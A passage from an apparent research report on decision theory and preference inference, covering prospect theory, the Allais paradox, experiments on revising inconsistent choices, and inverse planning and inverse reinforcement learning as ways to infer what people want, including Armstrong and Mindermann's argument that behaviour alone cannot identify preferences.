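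Prospect theory is a more serious example of such a rule, and it has made predictions that could fail. Its 1992 version implies that the usual pattern should reverse for small probabilities, so that people take risks for gains and avoid them for losses. Kühberger reports that an analysis of more than 40 studies of problems like the disease problem did not find that reversal. DeKay's variants show where the theory is too loose, since it can't make a prediction until someone chooses a reference point. If the theorist chooses it after seeing the answers, prospect theory only redescribes them. *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution* proposes another rule, which predicts that the value of a reward depends on how variable the context is and on how smaller contexts sit within larger ones. Its experiments found both effects.

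Researchers can also measure separately what the context changes. In 2014, Sher and McKenzie asked people to set salaries for two applicants for a programming job. One had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language and had better grades, and the other had written 70. People who saw both applicants offered more to the one with more experience, but people who saw only one offered more to the one with better grades. Sher and McKenzie also asked participants how much experience they thought was typical, and the answers depended on which applicants they had seen. When new participants were given those answers as background facts and judged one applicant each, the same reversal appeared. This was a real test because the experiment could have shown that beliefs made no difference.

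Whether a successful rule of this kind is compatible with Maria having one utility function depends on why context changes her choices. If the context changes her beliefs, as it did for the programmers, her utilities for outcomes can stay the same, and the exact reading may still hold. If it changes how much she cares about her goals, as in the airport, the rule may be stable even though her ranking of plans isn't, which is closer to the local reading. If she cares about the context for its own sake, like the guest who won't take the last apple, the context belongs in the description of the outcome.

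We can't tell which of these is true from good predictions alone. A formula that included the last two digits of a student's social security number might have predicted very well what she would pay for a keyboard, but it would be strange to conclude that she wanted the keyboard more because her number ended in 90.

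## Whether people correct their inconsistencies on reflection

On the corrected reading, Maria's choices would fit one utility function if she made no mistakes. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by showing people which of their choices conflict and letting them change their answers.

### The Allais problem

Many of these experiments use a problem that Allais devised in 1952. The lotteries over $2,400 and $2,500 described earlier are a later version of it. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original, with prizes in millions of French francs:

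| | Option P | Option Q |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of 500, 90% chance of nothing |

The common pattern is to take P in the first choice and Q in the second. If P has the higher expected utility in the first choice, cancelling the 0.89u(100) that both options share leaves

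0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If Q has the higher expected utility in the second choice, subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the inequality from the first choice. So no utility function fits both choices, as in the dollar version.

To see why independence is the axiom at fault, let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An 11% chance of playing L amounts to a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of nothing. In both choices, then, the options differ only in 11% of cases, where option P pays 100 and option Q gives L. In the other 89%, both options pay 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the choice, so someone who prefers 100 to L should take P both times, and someone who prefers L should take Q both times.

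This argument assumes that people treat an 11% chance of playing L as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries. Someone could give up this principle instead of independence, but it is hard to see why she would if she cared only about the prizes and their chances.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop expected utility theory, made the common choices himself when Allais put the problem to him. He then thought of the chances as a hundred numbered tickets, noticed that 89 of them paid the same whichever option he took, and switched to P in the second choice. He later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think there was an error. According to Mongin, he offered the problem as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and thought that experiments could help to define rationality.

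### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people problems like Allais's, then showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One defended the common choices and the other defended independence. When he then interviewed the participants, they moved towards independence, but they could easily have taken his explanations as a hint about the right answer.

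Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dropped the interview in their 1974 study. In their first experiment, 29 people made both choices. Those who had followed independence then read an argument for Allais's pattern, and those who had followed Allais's pattern read an argument for independence. When everyone chose again, 17 of the 29 followed Allais's pattern. If people had simply wanted to please the experimenters, they should have switched in both directions, and fewer of those who started with Allais's pattern would have kept it.

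The prizes were imaginary, though, and a second experiment suggested the opposite. Slovic and Tversky asked a new group to rate the arguments before choosing. This group tended to rate Allais's argument higher but mostly chose in line with independence. Mongin describes a similar mismatch in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, in which 19 people rated general rules out of ten. Ten of these people chose exactly as expected utility requires on problems like Allais's, but on average they rated a rule of preferring certainty above the rules behind expected utility.

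People can therefore endorse a rule without following it, so a researcher who wants to know what someone thinks on reflection needs to measure both endorsement and choice. Mongin proposes to count a person as rational if, after considering the reasons, her final choices agree with the rules she endorses. Someone who endorses a rule of preferring certainty, and goes on choosing P and then Q, would count as rational. Expected utility couldn't fit her choices even after she corrected her mistakes, though she could still rank all four lotteries without a cycle.

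### Choosing the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied what people do when shown that their choices break rules they had selected. They first showed 110 people, mainly students, a series of rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, a participant could let the experimenters apply it to lotteries she hadn't seen, or choose for herself later. Her payment could depend on either decision. She then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them designed to make people break the rules. If she broke a rule she had selected, the screen displayed the rule beside her choices. She could then change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

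About 85% of participants selected each rule, but those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. Their responses to the conflicts varied a lot between rules:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick a lottery from three, pick it from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
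| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of more money | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases people changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed both the rule and the choices.

Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a part, changing that part in the same way in both shouldn't change which one a person chooses. Allais's pattern breaks this rule, because his two pairs of lotteries differ only in what the shared 89% chance pays. Nobody who broke the rule wanted to drop it, but there were only 22 cases.

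People who left a conflict unresolved may not have been expressing a considered view. Ninety per cent of people selected the last rule in the table, and hardly anyone wants worse chances of more money, yet people left about half of their conflicts with that rule unresolved. They probably didn't see how the rule applied, or didn't care enough to work it out. The same could be true of many who left conflicts with independence unresolved, since both rules were about mixing lotteries. People may also have grown tired. In a version where choosing for yourself cost a dollar, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

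#### How much was pressure?

A participant might select a rule because it looks official, then change her choices because she is told they break it. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included opposites of the sensible rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about one person in ten selected each of these. When people's choices conflicted with such a rule, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. So the sensible rules had some appeal of their own, although 20% is high for rules that make no sense.

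For independence, the comparison came out much worse when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated it online with 500 people:

| | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| The opposite of independence | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Far more people selected independence than its opposite, but those who selected the opposite were just as willing to change their choices to fit it. A revision is therefore poor evidence that someone had recognised a mistake. Online participants also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Of those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average. If careful thought led people to independence, we would expect high scorers to move towards it more often than low scorers.

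Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, accounting for multiple answers from the same person. In their revisions, people clearly favoured the sensible rule over its opposite only for transitivity and for the rule about choosing from two or three lotteries. For some of the other rules, there may have been too few conflicts to show a difference. Only seven, for example, involved the opposite of "give the same answer to the same question". But the online experiment had hundreds of conflicts with independence and its opposite, so a small sample is a less likely explanation for the lack of a difference there.

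In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for the rule about choosing from two or three lotteries, but the effect was smaller. They suggest that people correct violations when a rule is simple enough for them to see what went wrong. They also note that Humphrey and Kruse recently found, as Slovic and Tversky did, that people keep violating independence after reading Savage's argument for it.

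#### Mistake or intention?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive. A sensible rule looks even better beside its absurd opposite, and nothing on the screen suggested why anyone might want to break it. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay for the same random number. In one pair, the numbers came out like this:

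| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. A person might still take the second because she would hate to end up with nothing after turning down €30.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Across four rules and 237 people, about a quarter of all cases were violations of one of these two kinds, and 70% of those were intentional.

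The definitions account for part of this result. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they broke a rule they had selected. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to people who had selected the rule at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. Leaving out people who never liked a rule makes more violations look like mistakes, since those people are the most likely to break it on purpose. But including them can make violations look intentional when they aren't. Someone who never selected a rule, broke it, and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything would count as an intentional violator, while a violation counted as a mistake only if the person made some effort to correct it. In about 29% of the intentional cases, people changed their minds about the rule. Many of the rest may reflect indifference or boredom.

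An extra group of 112 people saw the same lotteries in a plain list, with the prizes in order of size. One problem tested whether people gave the same answer to the same question, and in this format the questions really were repeated. Herweg and colleagues still classified 71% of the clear violations as intentional. That word seems too strong, because these people were more likely to be indifferent or, like some of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants, to want a mixture than to firmly believe in answering a question two ways. The plain list also made dominated lotteries easy to spot. Nobody chose one, whereas 52% of people had done so at least once in the other formats.

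### Revising without an argument

An experimenter can avoid much of the pressure by not mentioning rules. Crosetto and Gaudeul did this in a study of decoys. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, people saw their earlier decisions again and could revise them. The decoy's effect declined as people revised, which we would expect if, as Howes and colleagues proposed, decoys matter mainly while people are unsure what the options are worth.

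The decline alone doesn't prove that people were finding out what they really preferred. Suppose 60% of people choose flat B when a decoy favours it and 40% choose it when a decoy favours flat A. If half of each group then replaced their answers with a coin toss, the figures would become 55% and 45%, halving the decoy effect although nobody had learned anything. A better test is whether the same person ends up choosing the same flat whichever decoy she saw, and sticks with it when a third decoy appears.

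Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly object that without an explanation of the conflict, we can't tell whether the second answer is better informed than the first. In a survey about saving for retirement, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked for the same decision in different forms and pointed out where the answers disagreed, without stating a general rule. On average, people revised their answers in the direction that the independence axiom implies. This is better evidence than asking people again without pointing out the conflict, and retirement saving is closer to Maria's decisions than a lottery over francs is.

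These experiments support the corrected reading best for simple slips and for choices that depended on an extra option. They support it least for independence, where the result changes with the experiment's design. We would expect roughly this pattern if people could recognise a conflict once they saw it clearly, but didn't all agree that Allais's choices conflict with anything they care about.

### Mistakes about complexity

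Someone who stands by an odd choice may still be making a mistake she hasn't noticed. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for such mistakes by removing the risk from risky choices.

In ordinary experiments, people tend to value a small chance of a prize at more than it pays on average. Suppose Maria says that a 10% chance of $25 is worth $4 to her, although it pays only $2.50 on average. Prospect theory explains this by giving the 10% chance a decision weight above 0.10. Her valuation needn't be a mistake, because she might enjoy a long shot. Oprea also asked people to value the lottery's *mirror*, which pays 10% of $25 for certain. The mirror is just $2.50 described in an awkward way. If Maria says that it too is worth $4, the reason can't be a taste for risk, so she must have got the sum wrong or not bothered to do it.

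People valued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They appeared to show probability weighting and loss aversion even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and nobody could lose. People who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also tended to show them most strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing things with several parts.

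This would support the corrected reading, because we can tell whether someone has priced a mirror correctly without knowing their tastes. It might also explain Allais's pattern, which economists often attribute to people overweighting the 1% chance of getting nothing. If people overweight it because the lottery is hard to evaluate, the common choices contain an error even when people defend them.

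#### The dispute over the mirrors

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that Oprea's participants were confused about the task. Three quarters of them made at least one error on the training questions. When the critics excluded these participants, the anomalies in the mirrors seemed to disappear from the median answers. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that Oprea didn't explain how complexity would lead to the particular errors that prospect theory predicts.

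Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the anomalies remained in the smaller group's mean, and that the median summarized these data poorly. Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose ten people value a mirror worth $2.50, and six of them say $2.50 while four say $5. The median is $2.50, so the typical person has made no error, but the mean is $3.50 because four people gave twice the correct value.

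The reason people made errors in training matters more. Some may have failed the questions because they find this kind of calculation hard, and leaving them out would remove the people in whom complexity causes errors. Others may have read "10% of $25" as "a 10% chance of $25". Their prices for mirrors would then be prices for lotteries, so we would expect the two to match, and we couldn't tell from the experiment whether their lottery prices reflected errors or tastes.

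One could separate these groups by asking people, just before they name a price, how much money the mirror will pay. Those who answer "$25 or nothing" have misread it, while those who answer "$2.50" and then price it at $4 have read it correctly but made a strange mistake. Oprea's result shows that these anomalies can arise without risk in a typical experiment. Until someone asks this question, the result doesn't show how much of people's behaviour with lotteries would go away if they understood everything.

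### Uncovering a ranking or making one

Suppose Maria makes Allais's choices, sees the conflict and wants to remove it. She can take P both times or Q both times. Independence requires her to change one of her choices but doesn't determine which. She either decides by a ranking she already had or makes up her mind on the spot.

We mostly can't tell from the revision experiments which of these happened. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose their lotteries to cause as many violations as possible, and say that their experiment wasn't designed for detailed comparisons between original and revised choices. One participant did give a clue, saying that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they switched all of them to what the rule recommended.

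The participant may have had a slight preference that was hard to detect, and made errors because the options were so close. Or they may have had no preference between those options until they adopted one to fit the rule. If Maria couldn't decide between two careers, and then chose the one that fitted a principle she admired, she would have become more consistent, but we couldn't say she had been making a mistake before.

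A follow-up could test whether Maria uncovered a ranking she already had or made up her mind on the spot. A month after she resolves the conflict, the experimenter asks her about new lotteries with the same structure, without mentioning the rule. If she uncovered a ranking, her earlier choices on other problems should have predicted her resolution. If she made up her mind on the spot, they wouldn't have predicted it, though her new choices might still match it.

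#### Bernheim and Rangel's method

Economists who advise governments face a practical version of this problem because they usually judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. In 2007 and 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that doesn't require people to have a ranking. Under their method, plan A is better for Maria than plan B if she never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is worded and whatever other options she has.

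This relation can't form a cycle. Suppose A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A in this sense. If Maria were offered all three, she couldn't choose A because C is available, B because A is available, or C because B is available. But she has to choose one of them, so the three claims can't all be true.

The method avoids circular rankings by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Take the car buyer who, when she sees the cars in pairs, prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Suppose she picks the first when she sees all three. The method then counts the first car as better for her than the second, because she never takes the second when the first is available, and the second as better than the third for the same reason. But it can't rank the first against the third, because she takes the third from the pair and the first from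 the full set. In the disease problem, it couldn't rank the sure program against the gamble for anyone whose choice would change with the wording.

Bernheim and Rangel reduce the gaps by discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but only when there is independent evidence of the misunderstanding. For example, an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus doesn't want to be hit. We know this from which way she looked and what she believed about the traffic, without checking whether her choice fits a utility function.

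This makes the method a fair test of the corrected reading. We remove the choices we can show came from misunderstandings and see whether a full ranking is left. One might be left for someone who corrects her slips in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. But if someone understands Allais's argument and still takes P and then Q, we have nothing to remove, and expected utility still doesn't fit. People seldom give such clear evidence of what they have understood, though. If a homeowner buys flood insurance just after seeing a flood on the news, it is hard to tell whether the news misled her about the risk or reminded her of something she cares about.

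### The inner rational agent

Some economists go further and assume that removing a person's errors would reveal stable preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this *preference purification*. They object to this idea of an inner rational agent because nothing in psychology guarantees that such preferences exist.

If Maria had a perfect memory, unlimited attention and complete self-control, she would see at once that both wordings of the disease problem describe the same programs, but this wouldn't tell her which program to choose. She might feel more cautious when she thinks about the people she can save, and more willing to gamble when she thinks about those who will die, without making any error in reasoning. An economist who insists that her real preference must be the same under both wordings is adding a requirement that doesn't follow from removing her limitations.

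A defender of coherence can still require it without assuming an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* does this by treating coherence as a standard for preferences, just as consistency is a standard for beliefs. If Maria believes that the course starts on Monday and also that it starts on Tuesday, she has a mistake to correct, even if no inner agent knows the date.

This is a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, but preferences may differ from beliefs in a way that matters here. The course starts on one day or the other, so Maria can look it up. In the disease problem, she would be coherent if she settled on either the cautious answer or the bold one, and there may be no fact to look up that decides between them. The standard can therefore require her to change something even if there is no single ranking that she would have had all along, and the corrected reading needs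 such a ranking.

Glenn Harrison and Don Ross avoid the inner agent in a different way. Following Dennett, they treat a preference as a pattern that an observer uses to make sense of what someone does, not as a hidden state that causes behaviour. They estimate a person's attitude to risk from simple choices in a laboratory. They then use that estimate to judge whether she has chosen well among, say, insurance policies, and count departures from the pattern as errors.

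This resembles the descriptive sense of utility from the start of the report, with the advantage that the observer must commit to a function before looking at the insurance choices. But if Maria's insurance choices don't match her laboratory choices, the observer still has to explain why the laboratory choices should count for more. She may have been calmer in the laboratory and understood the options better. She may also have cared about different things, since the peace of mind that insurance brings wasn't at stake there. Chen and colleagues found that shoppers' consistency in an experiment barely predicted their consistency in the supermarket, which is a reason to be careful about relying on laboratory choices.

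#### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

These disagreements reflect a choice between two principles. The first is that what is good for Maria doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and the second is that she is the best judge of what is good for her, so whatever she chooses is best. An economist could accept both if context never affected her choices. But if she buys flight insurance at the airport and would refuse it in a grocery shop, the economist has to give up one principle, at least for that decision.

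Sugden thinks economists should stop looking for a person's true ranking and instead ask whether people have the opportunity to get what they want when they want it, even if they want different things in different places. This fits the local reading and doesn't require anybody to identify mistakes. But it gives economists little to say about an addict who wishes she could stop, or about a shop that uses scents to change its customers' mood.

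Keeping the first principle requires someone, usually the economist, to decide which features are irrelevant. The airport could reasonably matter to Maria, even though it may seem obviously irrelevant. If she says she wants her family to know she thought of them before she flew, the airport was a sensible place to think of it.

The economist also can't avoid the decision by giving each context one vote. Maria might have one consistent ranking of her plans at work, another at home and a third with her sister, but the majority vote could still favour plan A over B, B over C and C over A. The same thing happened when the three flats were compared on rent, journey and size.

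A more modest approach is to tell Maria what influenced her and ask whether she accepts it. If the agent admits that he showed her flat D only to make flat B look cheap, she may be annoyed and look at flat A again. In that case, her first choice was a mistake by her own standards, and we can say so without guessing what a perfect reasoner would have done. If she says she still likes B, it is hard to see by whose standards her choice would be a mistake.

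Knowing what causes an inconsistency doesn't always remove it. A dieter may know exactly why the cookie tempts him, and wish it didn't, but still be tempted. Maria's verdict could also depend on when we ask her. At work she may dismiss her wish for the café as a mood that comes over her when she is with her sister, and with her sister she may dismiss her wish for management as something she feels only when her boss is watching. If so, we can't yet tell from her reflection which ranking to keep.

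## Inferring what a person wants from imperfect choices

Even if Maria's verdict depends on when we ask her, an observer can still try to work out what she wants from what she does. Because she makes mistakes, her choices don't always show what she prefers. The observer therefore also needs a *decision model*, an account of how she turns her wants and beliefs into choices, including mistaken ones.

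### Inverse planning

A planner starts with wants and works out what to do. In *inverse planning*, an observer starts with what someone did and works out what she wanted. The observer lists the utility functions she might have, uses the decision model to calculate how likely each one makes her behaviour, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(U given her choices) ∝ P(her choices given U) × P(U)

Here P(U) is the probability the observer gave U beforehand, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

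Suppose Maria's sister thinks it equally likely that Maria wants to teach and that she wants to manage. Maria has one free evening a week, which she can spend helping at a homework club or taking a course on budgets. If she wants to teach, the club has a utility of 2 and the course 0. If she wants to manage, the course has a utility of 1 and the club 0. By the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1, she would pick the club 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. She picks the club, so the probability that she wants to teach rises from 0.5 to

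(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.77

If she picks it again the next week, the probability rises to 0.91.

Economists and computer scientists developed this kind of inference separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. Economists have used it since the 1980s to predict how people would respond to new policies. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the computer scientists' version, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in 2000. Early methods chose utilities that made the observed behaviour better than every alternative by some margin, which worked badly when people made mistakes. Later methods adopted the logit rule, and in 2008 one of them correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data not used to fit it. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of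 used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Route choice suits the method well because most drivers know where they are going and make the same kind of choice many times, whereas Maria chooses a career once or twice.

### Goals that predict the same behaviour

Even perfect choices can leave someone's goals unclear. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which could be because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

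Maria's enrolment on a teaching course is ambiguous too. One possible utility function gives her 10 points for working as a teacher, while another gives her 10 points for qualifying and none for the job. Both predict the same choices as long as everyone who qualifies becomes a teacher. Following the logic of the outcome devaluation experiments, we could tell them apart by seeing what Maria did if schools stopped hiring. She would drop out under the first function and carry on under the second.

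Observing someone in different circumstances can remove much of this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to reveal her utilities up to a constant. But such proofs assume that the observer already knows how she turns her goals into actions.

### When the decision model is wrong

People often make a plan and abandon it when a temptation gets close. A common explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that:

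value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose someone offers Maria either $50 in 10 days or $100 in 12 days:

| When she compares them | Value of the $50 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 |
| Day 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/4 = 25 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/3 = 33 |

Today she prefers the $100, but on day 10 she takes the $50. Impatience alone wouldn't cause this reversal. If each day of delay multiplied the value of a reward by the same fraction δ, she would always be comparing 50 with 100δ², and her preference would be the same every day.

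An observer who saw only the choice on day 10, and whose decision model left out discounting, would conclude that Maria would rather have $50 than $100. Because these are amounts of money, the observer would notice that something was wrong. But suppose that every Sunday Maria plans to study on Friday evening, and every Friday she goes out instead. The observer considers whether she cares more about her studies or about going out. If the decision model gives an evening out a probability of 27% in the first case and 88% in the second, then after five Fridays the odds are more than 350 to 1 that she cares more about going out, and more Fridays like these would only make the observer more certain.

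A model that allowed for temptation would predict an evening out on most Fridays in both cases, so her Friday choices would reveal little about what she wants, and her Sunday plans would matter more. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes a similar point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

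The formula gives Maria one ranking on Sunday and another on Friday, but it doesn't show that the Sunday ranking is the right one. An observer who calls the Friday ranking a bias has chosen to favor the Sunday one.

### People who see the reversal coming

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner who discount in this way. A *naive* planner expects her future self to value things as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts that her valuation will change.

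We can see the difference by applying the same numbers to a walk to lunch, with minutes instead of days. A doughnut is worth 50 to Maria, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 100. The doughnut shop is 10 minutes away, and the café is 2 minutes further along the same road. A detour reaches the café in 14 minutes without passing the doughnut shop.

If Maria is naive, she expects to reach the café by the short route, which is worth 7.7 to her now. But at the shop door, the doughnut is worth 50 to her and the café 33, so she goes in. If she is sophisticated, she knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth only 4.5 to her now. The detour is worth 100/15 = 6.7, so she takes it.

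The map that Evans and colleagues used also had a second branch of the doughnut shop, closer to the start. Someone who only wanted a doughnut should have gone there. So when a person walks past the nearer branch, heads for the café and then stops at the further branch, the researchers' program infers that she is either naive or choosing very erratically. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

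The program takes her utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness into account together, so it can find other explanations. The detour also passed a noodle shop. If the shop was closed, she might have been hoping to eat there, not knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen her choose the café twice. The explanations they rated highest were that she gave in to temptation on the short route and avoided it on the detour. In the second experiment, participants knew neither fact and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked those explanations higher.

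In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the detour. Of these, 54% inferred that she preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A program without temptation in its decision model inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The figure of 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so we can't tell whether most people would infer that she preferred the café, but about half of the participants did not just count her choices.

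These experiments show that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's. They can't show that either are right, because the walker was fictional and had no preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

The program had only a few decision models to choose from, all of them sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without restricting the models in advance. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a utility function and a *planner* that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. They then show that very different pairs can produce exactly the same behaviour:

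| Utility of teaching | Utility of management | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest utility | Teaching |
| −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest utility | Teaching |
| 0 | 0 | Follow the rule "choose teaching" | Teaching |

The same construction works for everything Maria would do in every possible situation, so more observations can't separate the three pairs, even though they could separate wanting the job from wanting the qualification. The differences matter because a helper who believed the second row and tried to give Maria what she wanted would keep her out of teaching.

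When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the utilities", turns the shortest pair that produces Maria's behaviour into a description of that behaviour. Another short instruction turns the description into a fixed rule with no goal, so the fixed rule is never much longer than the shortest pair. The program for the opposite of any pair also needs only two extra minus signs, one for the utilities and one for the planner.

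They also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is longer than the fixed rule, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. This argument is weaker, and they state it as a conjecture. Even a long description can be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. If Maria's brain applies a planner to a set of wants, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both, and the fixed rule would then have to contain them too.

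The problem of the opposite pair is harder to avoid. The sensible pair can be slightly shorter because it doesn't need the two extra minus signs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction was "take the lowest", the minimiser would be shorter.

This result is a serious problem for the corrected reading because, without an independent definition of "mistake", every utility function would fit Maria's corrected choices, including the exact opposite of hers.

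### What else an observer can use

People regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. One might be that people generally try to get what they want and do better when a problem is easy. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, and it rules out the minimiser.

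By making a strong assumption about a person's goals, researchers can also learn a lot about the rest of that person's mind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. They could then use where players served to infer what the players believed about their chances.

Shared assumptions help less in disputed cases. People disagree about whether Allais's choices are a mistake, so an observer relying on common sense would have no agreed answer about what Maria wants in that case.

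Maria could also tell the observer what she wants. This is often the best evidence, particularly for someone like the smoker, whose behaviour and wishes conflict. But speaking is behaviour too, and a person who minimised her utility might also report her wants backwards. To use what Maria says, the observer has to assume that she usually means it. The observer also needs a decision model for her statements, since the students who chose between jobs implied one preference when they picked a job and another when they named a salary.

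Evidence about how Maria reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in, and two exactly opposite utility functions could explain her move. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will lose.

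If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. But this works only if we know that the number in the code stands for her chance of winning. Brain signals aren't labelled, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each one stood for, and might need assumptions about Alice's goals to do it.

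Some recent work tries to learn more about how people decide. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about choosing tasks that reveal how people think as well as what they want. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model of someone's mind, uses it to infer that person's beliefs and goals, and then adjusts the model. A better fit can't rule out the minimiser, which fits just as well, so the results of these methods still depend on which models they consider. *AutoToM*, for example, assumes from the start that people act rationally given their beliefs and goals.

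### Modelling the limits of human thinking

An observer could assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, rather than assuming a long list of biases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach, known as *resource rationality*, as a possible answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. The approach predicts which mistakes people will make and gives more weight to decisions they thought about for longer.

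Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. It is also a normative assumption, because it assumes that people use their limited resources to raise their utility rather than lower it. That seems reasonable, and researchers can test its predictions.

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tested a decision model of this kind. They started from Howes and colleagues' explanation of decoy effects, in which people roughly calculate what each option is worth and also compare the options feature by feature. The model's exact calculations would have taken too long, so they trained neural networks to approximate them. They could then infer both a person's utilities and how error-prone she was.

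They compared this cognitive model with the logit rule and with a rival that learns context effects from data without any theory of where they come from. They also built a combination of the cognitive model and the rival. The table shows how badly each one predicted choices it had not seen, so lower numbers are better:

| What people chose | Logit rule | Rival | Cognitive model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
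| One of three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| The more compact of two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
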